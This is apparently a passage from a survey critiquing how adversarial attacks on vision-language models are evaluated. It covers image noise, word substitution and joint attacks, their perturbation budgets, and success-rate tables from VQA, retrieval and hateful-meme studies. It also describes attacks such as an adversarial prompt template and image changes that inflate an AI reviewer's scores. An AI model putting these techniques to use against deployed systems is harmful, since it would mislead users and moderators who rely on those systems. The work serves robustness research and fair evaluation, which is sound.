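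The argument from control is sound for an attacker who supplies only the picture, but some attackers supply the text or both inputs. *GhostPrompt* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes a prompt template with an adversarial ending on a prompt-sharing platform. Unsuspecting users then add their own images, so a text-only test is the realistic one. The author of a hateful meme, as in the experiments by Evtimov and colleagues, chooses both the picture and the caption. We can use the argument to decide which attack to worry about in a given setting, but the input an attacker controls isn't necessarily the weaker of the two.

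### The case for the text

The strongest numerical evidence that the text carries most of the weakness comes from Guan, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Robustness of Vision-Language Pretrained Models*. They attacked four VQA models, using full access to the models' weights. ViLT and VisualBERT are single-stream models, which process image and text tokens together in one sequence. VLE and LXMERT are dual-stream models, which process each input in its own network and exchange information between the networks through cross-attention.

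Their attack, called JMTFA, uses the model's attention to decide what to change. An attention weight measures how much one token contributes to the representation of another. For a single-stream model with *n* layers, the attack computes a relevance score:

$$\hat{A} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_h\Big[\big(A_i \odot \nabla A_i\big)^{+}\Big]_{\text{norm}}$$

Here *A<sub>i</sub>* holds the attention weights in layer *i*, ∇*A<sub>i</sub>* is the gradient of the output with respect to them, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The attack keeps the positive values, normalises them, averages over the attention heads *h* and multiplies the results across layers. A token scores highly if the model attends to it and that attention affects the answer. Dual-stream models need an extra term for cross-attention.

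The image attack then runs 40 steps of PGD on the image features, weighted by their relevance. The text attack uses BERT-Attack, but ranks words by their relevance scores instead of its usual ranking. It chooses from 48 candidates per word, filters out antonyms and replaces up to three words. The joint attack does both. The success rates on 5,000 VQAv2 questions were as follows, in percent.

| Model | Image only | Text, 1 word | Text, 2 words | Text, 3 words | Image and 3 words |
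|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ViLT | 57.98 | 18.69 | 34.11 | 50.95 | 85.52 |
| VisualBERT | 53.42 | 28.41 | 32.74 | 37.68 | 76.49 |
| LXMERT | 55.50 | 33.93 | 48.69 | 59.45 | 84.14 |
| VLE | 68.06 | 26.54 | 51.03 | 66.49 | 88.27 |

The image budget is 8/255 for the first three models and 14/255 for VLE. When Guan and colleagues gave VLE the same 8/255 as the others, the image attack succeeded on 52.83% of questions, well below the 66.49% for three words. (Their discussion credits the text attack on VLE with 80.50%, but in their table that figure belongs to a joint attack.)

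At equal image budgets, changing three words does more damage than pixel noise to both dual-stream models and less to both single-stream ones. Guan and colleagues conclude that dual-stream models seem to rely more on the text. This conclusion is reasonable but tentative, since there are only two models of each kind and they also differ in their image and text encoders. The pattern disappears with a limit of one word, because the text attack then does slightly better on VisualBERT than on VLE.

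Guan and colleagues also tested three of the models on visual spatial reasoning, where the model judges whether a sentence such as "the cup is left of the plate" is true of a picture. Changing three words worked better than the image attack on VisualBERT (32.00% against 26.86%) and on LXMERT (59.73% against 37.20%). On LXMERT, the text attack also worked better than the joint attack, which reached 53.97%, although they write that changing both inputs was consistently better. A variant of the joint attack with an added loss term reached 91.20%, but they report no image-only result for that variant.

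### Whether low text scores mean robust text

When the text attack may change only one word, the image looks like the weaker input on every model in the VQAv2 table, by more than 20 points. Much of that gap comes from the one-word limit. Allowing three words raises the text attack's success rate from 18.69% to 50.95% on ViLT and from 26.54% to 66.49% on VLE, while doubling the image budget from 4/255 to 8/255 adds only 0.5 to 3 points on the three models tested at both values. A one-word comparison therefore measures the image attack near its maximum success rate and the text attack far below its own. Guan and colleagues also list as a limitation that BERT-Attack can fail to make a substitution when it may replace only one word. On VisualBERT, however, two more words add only 9 points, so its text input may really be more robust than its image input.

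The text input looks even weaker when attacks don't rely on substituting whole words. Wang and colleagues also built a text version of their attack, again on VQAv2. They appended a learned prompt to the question and optimised it as a series of vectors, which need not correspond to real words. With ordinary PGD, this forced the chosen reply on 100% of the original image-question pairs and 91.0% of pairs with an unrelated image. The corresponding image attack on InternVL-2.5 succeeded on 92.0% and 15.0%. The text attack's rates show that the model has no general resistance to changes on the text side, although they do not describe a practical attack on a question, since no user could type such a prompt.

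A 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, *Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models*, compared the two inputs on CLIP, using the hateful memes dataset. The researchers applied the fast gradient sign method and PGD to each input in turn and measured the F1 score, which combines how many hateful memes the model catches with how often its accusations are right. They conclude that the image is consistently the weaker side. Their scores do not support this:

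| Input attacked | F1, single-step attack | F1, PGD |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 75.00 | 75.00 |
| Image | 64.00 | 62.34 |
| Text | 63.55 | 62.29 |
| Both | 62.60 | 61.12 |

The text attack lowered F1 as much as the image attack did, or very slightly more. Both methods change continuous values, so the text attack presumably altered word vectors instead of swapping words. If so, the image's apparent advantage as a target disappeared once both inputs allowed the same kind of search. The researchers also report larger shifts in CLIP's internal representations when they attacked the image, but a larger shift matters little if it doesn't cause more errors. In 2026 Rashid and Rivas repeated this kind of comparison with a second dataset, of suspicious car parts, and again called the image CLIP's primary vulnerability, with the most severe and unstable losses.

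Loosening the limit on words also makes the changes less likely to preserve the correct answer, because three words are nearly half of an average VQAv2 question. Guan and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the old and new questions, which is a lenient threshold. They also asked five students, all native English speakers, to compare 1,000 pairs of original and altered questions and rate from 0 to 1 how well the meaning was preserved. The average ratings ranged from 0.42 to 0.60, which is hard to square with their description of the altered questions as largely indistinguishable from the originals. The lowest rating, 0.42, was for LXMERT, one of the models on which text attacks did best relative to image attacks. Some of the successful three-word attacks therefore probably changed the question's meaning, and the model answered the new question correctly.

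This does not mean that an attack on the text has to change the question's meaning. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) cites earlier work in which people wrote questions to fool a VQA model and significantly reduced its accuracy. A person can write a fair question that is hard for the model, whereas word substitution only tries small changes to an existing question. The true weakness of the text input probably lies between JMTFA's one-word and three-word scores, and could be higher with a better way of generating questions.

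The kind of image change matters just as much. In *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026) altered images with ordinary corruptions such as blur, fog and compression instead of optimised noise, and altered prompts with typos, synonyms and distracting text. They tested four recent models on locating objects, which is a different task from VQA. On pictures of a single object, Qwen3-VL failed in 4.2% of cases with image corruptions, 43.2% with text changes and 52.6% with both. Changing the image alone was never significantly the most effective option for any of the four models. Zini and colleagues' near-total success against an earlier Qwen model therefore seems to depend on gradient access to the vision encoder, although the two experiments also differ in task and in what counted as a failure.

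JMTFA's results only partly support the idea that one input carries most of the weakness. In the VQAv2 table, the better single-modality attack achieves between 68% and 77% of the joint attack's success rate. The other single-modality attack achieves 60% on ViLT, 66% on LXMERT and 75% on VLE, so neither input is clearly dominant on those models. One input stands out only on VisualBERT, where the image attack reaches 70% of the joint rate and the text attack 49%. The joint attack also beats the better single-modality attack by 20 to 28 percentage points on every model, so an attacker who ignored either input would miss many successes. However, as in the visual entailment experiments that led to Co-Attack, the image and text rates add up to more than the joint rate on all four models, so the joint attack may never have needed to change both inputs.

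## What counts as an equal budget for pixels and words

In the JMTFA experiments, raising the text limit from one word to three took the text attack on LXMERT from well behind the image attack to slightly ahead of it. Neither limit is the correct one, because nobody knows how many changed words are equivalent to a given change in pixels. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that an altered image can look exactly like the original, but a reader can always tell two different sentences apart. Researchers who want equal budgets therefore have to choose what to equalise, such as the size of the change, its visibility or the attacker's effort.

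### Measuring a change to an image

Let δ be the list of changes to the pixel values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers measure its size with three norms:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_0 = \#\{j : \delta_j \neq 0\}$$

The L-infinity norm, the one in all the image budgets so far, is the largest single change. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, so it grows with both the number of changes and their size. The L0 norm counts the changed positions and ignores how far each one moved. The three are related by

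$$\|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\|\delta\|_0}\;\|\delta\|_\infty$$

and the two sides are equal when every changed value moves by the same amount.

A colour image of 384 by 384 pixels has 442,368 values. Changing every value by 16/255 gives an L2 change of √442,368 × 16/255, or about 41.7, and changing every value by 2/255 gives about 5.2. Turning a black square of 24 by 24 pixels white gives an L2 change of about 41.6, and a square of 3 by 3 pixels gives 5.2. Faint noise over the whole picture can therefore have about the same L2 norm as a white square covering 0.4% of it. Compared with the 16/255 noise, that square has an L-infinity norm about 16 times larger and an L0 norm 256 times smaller.

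Resolution also affects how large an L2 change a given L-infinity limit permits. Guan and colleagues resized images to 384 by 384 for three of their models and to 576 by 576 for VLE, which also had the larger image limit of 14/255. Compared with a limit of 8/255 on the smaller images, VLE's limit is 1.75 times as large in the L-infinity norm but permits an L2 change up to 2.6 times as large (54.8 against 20.9).

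Attacks do not always change pixels by as much as the limit allows. *CoGA* reports the peak signal-to-noise ratio of its altered images, a logarithmic measure of the average squared change in which higher values mean fainter changes. For VQA on BLIP, the ratio was about 34.2 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 5/255 per value under a limit of 8/255. Wu and colleagues treat anything above 30 decibels as visually indistinguishable from the original. A limit of 16/255 is standard in this literature, but an attack that used the same share of it would have a ratio of about 28 decibels, below that threshold.

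### How the choice of norm matters

Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024), in *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, tested attacks that could change only 4, 9 or 16 pixels, but by any amount, which the usual L-infinity limits would not allow. They attacked four models that match images with text, including CLIP and ALIGN, and two ordinary image classifiers. All six models classified ImageNet photographs, and the image-text models did so by choosing among captions such as "a photo of" followed by a label.

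The attacker could see the model's probabilities but not its weights. It searched using differential evolution, which started with 300 random sets of pixels, combined the better ones into new candidates and kept the best 300 each round. The search could query the model up to 30,000 times per image. The pixels could lie anywhere in one version of the attack, but had to form a row, column, diagonal or square in the others.

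A square of 16 pixels, 0.019% of the image area, made ALIGN misclassify 99% of the images. Even if each of the 48 values in the square had moved from one extreme to the other, the L2 change would be only 6.9, while noise at 16/255 over the same image could reach 31.4. The square is therefore a much smaller change than ordinary adversarial noise by the L0 and L2 norms, but an L-infinity limit of 16/255 rules it out.

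Even attacks that change the same number of pixels can differ in strength, depending on how the pixels are arranged. When Botocan and colleagues tried to force a particular wrong label on CLIP, 16 scattered pixels succeeded on 68% of images and a square of 16 pixels on 50%. On ALIGN, the square did better. The researchers suggest that the difference comes from the image encoders. CLIP's encoder cuts the picture into patches, and scattered pixels reach more of them, while ALIGN's uses small filters that a compact square can fill entirely.

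These results come from classification, and the attacker had 30,000 queries. With the same number of queries but no evolutionary search, random squares still fooled ALIGN 85% of the time. The experiment shows that a change can be tiny in one norm and still very effective, but it does not measure how easily such a change would fool a VQA model.

Later evidence on newer models is harder to interpret. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) tested image attacks that raise the review score a model gives a scientific paper. The table shows the average rise in score for PGD and its variant APGD, which use the L-infinity norm, and for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the L2 norm.

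| Model | PGD, L-infinity | APGD, L-infinity | Carlini–Wagner, L2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 11.14 | 12.71 | 9.83 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 12.78 | 14.11 | 9.91 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 12.64 | 13.97 | 9.17 |

The L2 attack is the weakest on all three models, but it also uses a different optimiser. On Qwen, the gap between the two L-infinity attacks (1.57) is larger than the gap between PGD and the L2 attack (1.31), so the norm may not be the reason the L2 attack is weakest.

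### Limiting a change to the words

The most common text limit caps the number of replaced words. This is an L0 limit, and Guan and colleagues write it as one. A typical joint attack therefore combines two kinds of limit, since it can change every pixel a little but can replace only a few words, though it may change those completely. In this respect a word swap is more like the 16-pixel attack than like PGD.

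Using the L0 norm for both inputs would not solve the problem. Yin and colleagues count an average of 6.21 words per question in the VQAv2 validation set, so one word is about 16% of an average question. Repainting 16% of a photograph would be obvious, and a limit of 0.019% would not allow even one word of a question to change.

The search space is also far smaller for text than for images. With ten candidates for each word, changing one word of an average question gives about 62 possible sentences, and an attacker can try them all. With 48 candidates per word, JMTFA's setting, one change gives about 300 sentences, and up to three changes in a six-word question give about 2.2 million before any filtering. For the image, even a limit of 2/255 lets each of the 442,368 values take five whole-number settings. This gives 5 to the power of 442,368 possible images, a number with about 309,000 digits.

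Most of those images would have no effect, so the image attack is not stronger by anything close to that ratio. In the visual entailment experiments by Zhang and colleagues, for instance, one-word changes usually beat image noise on TCL. The difference in size matters more for the search. Once an attacker has tried all 62 sentences, a better algorithm can't improve the result, but an image attack could always have missed a more effective image.

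The other common limit is a minimum similarity between the sentence encoder's vectors for the old and new questions. A threshold of 0.95 allows an angle of about 18° between the vectors, and 0.5 allows 60°. These numbers mean little unless we know which encoder produced the vectors. BERT-Attack's much lower similarity scores on short texts suggest that the scores also depend on length.

### How stricter limits on meaning affect text attacks

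Morris and colleagues measured how much the success of text attacks depends on these thresholds. They studied TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms. Human judges rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that an altered text kept the original meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues argue that an acceptable attack should average at least 4, the rating for "agree".

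They then looked for thresholds that would satisfy the judges and settled on a minimum similarity of 0.9 between the old and new word and 0.98 between the old and new sentence, along with an automatic grammar check. The average ratings rose to about 4, and the attack mostly stopped working. The table shows success rates in percent against BERT, all using TextFooler's search method. The task in the first three datasets is to judge the sentiment of reviews, and in the last two it is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

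| Dataset | Original limits | Stricter limits | Stricter limits without the word threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 74.6 |
| MR | 86.6 | 10.6 | 52.9 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | 69.8 |
| MNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | 82.7 |

The right-hand column is the most relevant to VQA. With a sentence threshold of 0.98 but no threshold for individual words, the attack succeeded on more than half of the examples in every dataset. VLATTACK and VQAttack both use a sentence threshold of 0.95, and neither paper gives a word threshold. Their limit is probably stricter than it looks because the questions are so short, but it does not guarantee that the meaning stays the same.

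Equal limits also reversed a published ranking. The TextFooler paper reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but TextFooler used looser limits. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, GeneticAttack's succeeded more often, at 95.0% versus 91.1% with TextFooler's original settings and 12.0% versus 10.6% with the strict ones. A new joint attack that also loosens the text limit could appear better for the same reason.

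*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) accepts the criticism but objects to the drawbacks of tighter thresholds, and proposes a better sentence encoder instead. On its own measure, the "real attack success rate", attacks with the new encoder scored 1.2 to 5.1 times as high as attacks with existing ones. If the encoder can make that much difference, two papers that use different encoders may impose quite different limits even when both report a threshold of 0.95.

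None of these experiments involved images. If the same collapse occurred in VQA, text changes alone would rarely succeed under strict limits, and most of a joint attack's success would have to come from the image changes or from their interaction with the text changes.

### The settings in published attacks

The table gives the main settings for five joint attacks.

| Attack and source | Image limit | Image steps | Words changed | Candidates per word | Minimum sentence similarity |
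|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Attack, Zhang and colleagues | 2/255 | 10 | 1 | 10 | not stated |
| VLATTACK, Yin and colleagues | 16/255 | 40 | 1 | not stated | 0.95 |
| VQAttack, Yin and colleagues | 16/255 | 20 | no cap stated | not stated | 0.95 |
| JMTFA, Guan and colleagues | 8/255 (14/255 for VLE) | 40 | up to 3 | 48 | 0.5 |
| *CoGA* | 8/255 | 10 | no fixed cap | not stated | not stated |

The image limits differ by a factor of eight, and newer work has widened the range. *GapAttack* (2026), an image-only attack on models that match images with text, uses 32/255. Limits are more consistent in research on retrieval. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) combines an image limit of 8/255 with a text limit of one word and ten candidates. Its text limit is the same as Co-Attack's, but its image limit is four times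 as large.

Some researchers limit the share of words an attack can change instead of the number. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) allows changes to 10% of the tokens and finds that text attacks are generally less effective than image attacks. On an average VQAv2 question, 10% is less than one word. A percentage limit that allows some changes to a long document can therefore rule out any change to a question.

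Researchers often choose a limit for practical reasons. In VLATTACK, Yin and colleagues took 16/255 from earlier work on transfer attacks, but lowered it to 4/255 for the task of locating an object, to make differences between methods clearer. Guan and colleagues chose 14/255 for VLE "based on empirical observations". These decisions are understandable, but they mean that researchers chose some limits with the results in view. If a limit is so loose that every method succeeds, or so tight that none does, the methods will look alike even if some are better than others.

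Limits can also differ within a single comparison. On ALBEF, the VQA success rates that *CoGA* lists for Co-Attack and two image-only methods match those in VQAttack to the second decimal. On BLIP, the corresponding rates are identical to those in VLATTACK. Wu and colleagues seem to have copied these numbers from the two earlier papers, which both used an image limit of 16/255. If so, CoGA beat these methods with half their image budget, which makes its result more impressive in that respect. The text limits are harder to compare. The average similarity between CoGA's altered and original questions on BLIP was 0.91, below the 0.95 that VLATTACK required of every question, but the two papers may have used different encoders.

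### The joint attack's larger allowance

All five attacks in the table give the joint attacker a full image budget and a text budget as well. If the image limit is ε and the text limit is *k* words, the three attackers have these budgets:

$$\text{image only: } (\varepsilon,\, 0) \qquad \text{text only: } (0,\, k) \qquad \text{joint: } (\varepsilon,\, k)$$

The joint attacker therefore gets both the image and text budgets, while each rival gets only one. Under Co-Attack's settings, for instance, the image attacker searches for one altered image to go with the original question. The joint attacker can alter the image just as much and can also pair it with any of about 62 other questions.

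This design is reasonable for measuring how much damage an attacker with access to both inputs could do, since being able to edit the question gives the attacker no reason to edit the photograph less. But papers often conclude that spreading a change over two inputs is more effective than concentrating it in one. The usual design cannot support that conclusion, because the joint attacker makes a larger total change than an attacker limited to one input.

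JMTFA is the only one of the five with published VQA results at several values of both limits. The table shows success rates on ViLT, in percent.

| Image limit | No words changed | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No change | 0 | 18.69 | 34.11 | 50.95 |
| 4/255 | 55.75 | not reported | not reported | 81.48 |
| 8/255 | 57.98 | not reported | not reported | 85.52 |

With half the image limit and three words, the joint attack succeeds on 81.48% of questions, compared with 57.98% for the image attack alone at the full limit. The other models show the same pattern. With half the image limit, the joint attack beats the better of the two full-budget single attacks by about 23 percentage points on VisualBERT, 13 on LXMERT and 12 on VLE.

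So the joint attack's lead does not depend on the larger image limit. This is good evidence for joint attacks, but the handicap was light, because halving the image limit barely weakens JMTFA's image attack and the joint attacker kept its full budget of three words. A fairer test would cut the text budget too, but Guan and colleagues did not report those results.

### Ways to equalise the budgets

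The most direct remedy is to divide one budget between the two inputs. Suppose the single-modality attackers may use up to ε<sub>max</sub> on the image or *k*<sub>max</sub> words on the question. The joint attacker then has to satisfy

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_{\max}} + \frac{k}{k_{\max}} \le 1$$

With limits of 8/255 and three words, a joint attacker who changes one word has 5.3/255 left for the image, and one who changes two words has 2.7/255. This rule removes the extra allowance, but it assumes that the full image budget is worth as much as the full text budget and that equal fractions of a budget are worth the same. In JMTFA's case, a joint attacker could give up half of the image budget and lose little effectiveness. The rule also fails when the text limit is one word, as in Co-Attack and VLATTACK, because changing that word uses the whole budget and any joint attack would exceed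 it.

Another idea is to measure both changes inside the model, where images and words are both vectors. *Band Together* (2026), on attacks against recommender systems, limits the norm of the changes to each item's image and text vectors. A change to a text vector is continuous, so an attacker could halve it. However, the two vectors may have quite different scales, so the paper sets a separate limit for each. There may also be no real sentence that produces the altered text vector.

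**Human detection** can be measured in the same unit for images and text. Morris and colleagues showed judges a mix of real and altered sentences and asked which ones a computer had changed. The judges were right 69.2% of the time for TextFooler and 58.8% for the stricter version, compared with 50% for guessing. One could run the same test on images and choose the pixel limit at which people do equally well. None of the five joint attacks used such a test to set its limits.

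A joint attack would need a tighter limit on each input than an attack on one input alone, since the viewer has two chances to notice a change. If people notice the altered image 20% of the time and the altered question 20% of the time, independently, they notice at least one of them 36% of the time. To keep the overall rate at 20%, the attacker would have to reduce each rate to about 11%.

This approach assumes that the attacker cares mainly about avoiding detection and that the judges resemble the people who will see the attack. It also doesn't measure whether the attack changes the correct answer. Morris and colleagues give the example of changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" in a line of Shakespeare. The new line reads naturally but means something else, while an obvious misspelling can leave the meaning intact.

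A related proposal uses the model instead of a human as the judge. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) increases a change step by step and records how often the model's response changes. For text, it measures the size of a change by the share of characters affected. GPT-4o changed more than 30% of its responses under each of three kinds of text attack, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most stable of the models. In some ranges, a larger change made little further difference. This method could put pixels and words on one scale, but using it to find the weaker input would be circular, because the limits would be chosen so that the model reacts equally to both. It would make more sense as a starting point for testing whether two equally effective changes work better together than alone.

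**Matching computation** is the only one of these remedies in regular use. VQAttack usually computes two gradients per step, so Yin and colleagues ran it for 20 steps and ran the image-only attacks and Co-Attack for 40. The 2026 retrieval attack with the 8/255 limit uses 50 steps, and its evaluation includes versions of the competing attacks that run for 50 steps instead of their usual 10.

VLATTACK spends 20 of its 40 steps on the image alone and, if the single-input attacks fail, divides the other 20 among the altered questions. With three altered questions, each gets six steps. The success rate was highest when the first stage had only 5 steps, but Yin and colleagues kept 20 because the shorter first stage led to more changes to the text. Even with an equal number of steps, they could therefore still choose how much the attack would rely on changing the text.

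Giving each attack equal computation makes sense if time or money limits the attacker. The resulting changes may still differ in size and visibility, and counting steps ignores the queries a text attack needs to test its candidates. More queries also don't always increase success by much. Under the strict limits of Morris and colleagues, GeneticAttack made about 4,432 queries per example and TextFooler about 27, but their success rates differed by only 1.4 percentage points.

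The last option is to report **a grid over both budgets** instead of choosing a single exchange rate, as in the ViLT table but with every cell filled. Readers can then apply whatever rate they find reasonable. For example, someone who thinks one word is worth 4/255 can compare the cells that have equal total budgets at that rate. If the joint attack wins under every plausible rate, that result doesn't depend on which rate is chosen.

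Comparing attacks on a grid still requires assuming that its axes are the right ones, since a table in L2 and sentence similarity might look different from one in L-infinity and word counts. It also requires assuming that the attack in each cell is about as strong as the limits allow. A grid takes more work to produce, but the extra work would have been modest for JMTFA, because only four cells per model are missing. Those cells combine one or two changed words with an altered image, and a joint attacker on a divided budget would have to operate there.

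## Whether the single-modality baselines are equally strong

Two attacks with the same pixel limit can have very different success rates, because success also depends on how well each attack searches within that limit. This varies with the attack's loss, its optimiser, the network layer it tries to disturb and the settings the researchers chose. A joint attack with a better image component than the image-only baseline may therefore succeed more often even if its text change contributes nothing.

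Let *J* be the joint attack's success rate and *I*<sub>old</sub> the rate of the image-only rival. Let *I*<sub>new</sub> be the rate that the joint attack's own image component would reach if the text stayed the same. Then

$$J - I_{\text{old}} = (J - I_{\text{new}}) + (I_{\text{new}} - I_{\text{old}})$$

Papers usually report the left side, but only *J* − *I*<sub>new</sub> measures what the text change adds. The rest comes from improved image attacks, which an attacker could use without changing the text.

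### Co-Attack and its rivals

Zhang and colleagues compared Co-Attack with several image-only attacks. Fooling VQA searches with Adam, an optimiser normally used for training networks, while SSAP uses ordinary PGD. They also ran SSAP with momentum, which carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, and with scale invariance, which averages the gradient over five copies of the image with rescaled pixel values. They gave Co-Attack the scale-invariant optimiser as well. All the methods targeted the model's answer scores on visual entailment and its internal representations on retrieval. The comparison included no text-only attacks.

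The table gives success rates in percent. The retrieval columns are for first-place caption retrieval on Flickr30K, and CLIP is the vision transformer version.

| Attack | Input changed | Entailment, ALBEF | Entailment, TCL | Retrieval, ALBEF | Retrieval, CLIP |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fooling VQA | Image | 58.21 | 51.88 | 12.80 | 9.90 |
| SSAP | Image | 77.30 | 72.47 | 66.10 | 56.20 |
| SSAP, momentum | Image | 76.58 | 71.80 | 61.20 | 48.10 |
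| SSAP, scale-invariant | Image | 70.18 | 68.89 | 70.20 | 58.90 |
| Uncoordinated joint attack | Both | 70.57 | 66.46 | 65.70 | 64.00 |
| Co-Attack | Both | 79.27 | 76.43 | 70.60 | 73.80 |
| Co-Attack, scale-invariant | Both | 76.33 | 74.94 | 72.20 | 74.40 |

On entailment, Co-Attack beats SSAP by 2.0 percentage points on ALBEF and 4.0 on TCL. The uncoordinated joint attack does worse than SSAP by more than 6 points on both models. SSAP beats Fooling VQA by 19 points on ALBEF, although both change only the image. If Fooling VQA had been the only baseline, Co-Attack's lead on ALBEF would have been 21 points instead of 2.

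On ALBEF retrieval, Co-Attack leads SSAP by 4.5 points when both methods use the ordinary optimiser and by 2.0 when both use the scale-invariant one. Ordinary Co-Attack is only 0.4 points ahead of scale-invariant SSAP, and it falls behind when the cutoff is five captions (60.5% against 61.5%) or ten (53.5% against 54.7%). So Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that Co-Attack outperforms all the baselines is a little too strong. On the larger MSCOCO dataset, however, switching both methods to the scale-invariant optimiser widened Co-Attack's lead from 4.5 points to 7.8.

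The CLIP result is much better evidence for the joint attack. Co-Attack leads there by 17.6 points with the ordinary optimiser and 15.5 with the scale-invariant one, so the optimiser explains little of the lead. The loss may explain more. SSAP scores the same on CLIP as the image component of the uncoordinated attack, so an independently chosen word adds 7.8 points. The other 9.8 come from Co-Attack's loss, which pushes the image away from the altered caption as well as from the original image. An image-only attack could also push the image away from the *original* caption. Zhang and colleagues' comparison does not include that attack, so it is unclear how many of the 9.8 points require a change to the text.

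In the ALBEF results, whether the joint attack comes out ahead depends on which attack it is compared with. In Zhang and colleagues' initial analysis on Flickr30K, the image-only attack on the merged representation succeeded on 60.00% of images and the uncoordinated joint attack on 65.70%, a lead of 5.7 points for the joint attack. In the later comparison, the joint attack still scores 65.70%, but SSAP scores 66.10%, so the joint attack trails by 0.4 points. On MSCOCO, SSAP's scores match the earlier image-only scores exactly. Zhang and colleagues do not explain what changed on Flickr30K.

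### Internal representations or answer scores

The target of the attack makes an even larger difference on entailment. In the initial analysis, the uncoordinated joint attack targeted ALBEF's internal representation and succeeded on 52.72% of examples. In the comparison with Co-Attack, what appears to be the same attack succeeded on 70.57%. Zhang and colleagues describe only one change between the two, which is that all the entailment attacks now target the answer scores. This is probably the cause, although they didn't test it in isolation.

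The image-only attack gained about twice as much from the switch. The table shows success rates in percent, with the full merged representation as the internal target.

| Model | Target | Image only | Both, uncoordinated | Joint lead |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ALBEF | Internal representation | 42.28 | 52.72 | +10.44 |
| ALBEF | Answer scores | 77.30 | 70.57 | −6.73 |
| TCL | Internal representation | 32.91 | 49.92 | +17.01 |
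| TCL | Answer scores | 72.47 | 66.46 | −6.01 |

The two image-only attacks may differ in other details, but the reversal is large and appears on both models. A weak image attack leaves many examples where changing a word can still flip the answer. A strong one leaves fewer, and a word chosen without regard to the image attack could undo more of its successes.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give a general reason why the target matters. They call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser can fail, because it may reach the highest possible loss without changing the output. Distance from the original representation is an inconsistent loss, because a representation can move a long way in a direction that doesn't affect the answer.

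This matters for VQA because an attacker who has only a pre-trained surrogate often has to attack its internal representations, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that joint attacks look best in that setting. The advantage is real for an attacker with no better option, but it arises partly because the image loss is weak, not because the model is robust to image changes.

### Image attacks compared under equal settings

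Researchers who study image classifiers have examined this problem in much more detail. They compare transfer attacks, and many of the methods are additions to PGD that an attacker could also use in a joint attack.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) re-evaluated 23 such attacks in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* and judged only about half of the earlier comparisons fair. Some attacks compute the gradient on several randomly altered copies of the image at each step and average the results, which makes the adversarial image less specific to the surrogate. A common fault was to compare newer attacks of this type, which used many copies, with older ones that used a single copy.

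For example, an attack called VT adds random noise to each copy of the image, while the older DI resizes and pads the image. When Zhao and colleagues transferred adversarial images from an Inception network to a ResNet, VT with 20 copies succeeded on 68.62% and DI with one copy on 65.38%, but DI with 20 copies reached 76.46%. In their tests, DI outperformed all later attacks of its type when each used the same number of copies. SGA, the joint retrieval attack, has a similar advantage over rivals that use a single copy, because it optimises over copies of the image at five sizes.

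Even an equal number of steps can favour one method. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks with momentum reached their best transfer rates within about 10 steps and sometimes got worse afterwards, while other types needed more steps. They recommend plotting success against the number of steps. The choice of layer also matters for attacks that disturb a network's intermediate features. These attacks always transferred best when they targeted a middle layer, and did much worse when they targeted the last. A feature attack designed for one architecture may therefore be a poor baseline on another unless the experimenter chooses the layer again.

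Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, object to testing each new idea only on top of a basic optimiser, because a better optimiser might bring the same benefit. They built TA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 30 methods, gave every attack the same limits of 8/255 and 100 steps, and searched for the best combination of optimiser and image alterations. The best combination reduced the victim models' average accuracy to 42.42%. Adding scale invariance, which helps when used alone, weakened the attack slightly, leaving accuracy at 43.12%. Also adding a method that mixes in other images left it at 44.11%.

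Newer work has the same problem. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 100 attacks. Its untargeted attacks on a single surrogate used a ResNet-50, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 10 steps. The basic iterated attack had an average success rate of 27.7% over 13 models and defences, and adding momentum raised it to 38.3%. VMI-FGSM, which also corrects each gradient using nearby points, reached 52.7%. Several later methods did worse than VMI-FGSM, including AI-FGTM at 36.3% and AdaMSI-FGM at 39.9%. OPS, the best attack that used altered copies of the image, reached 91.2%.

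With the same pixel limit and surrogate, image-only attacks ranged from 28% to 91%, a wider gap than that reported between most joint attacks and their rivals. The strongest methods often compute many gradients per step, and Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report this computation. They also warn against directly comparing categories of attack that could be combined. Comparing a new joint attack with an old image attack has this flaw, since either could use the newest image optimiser.

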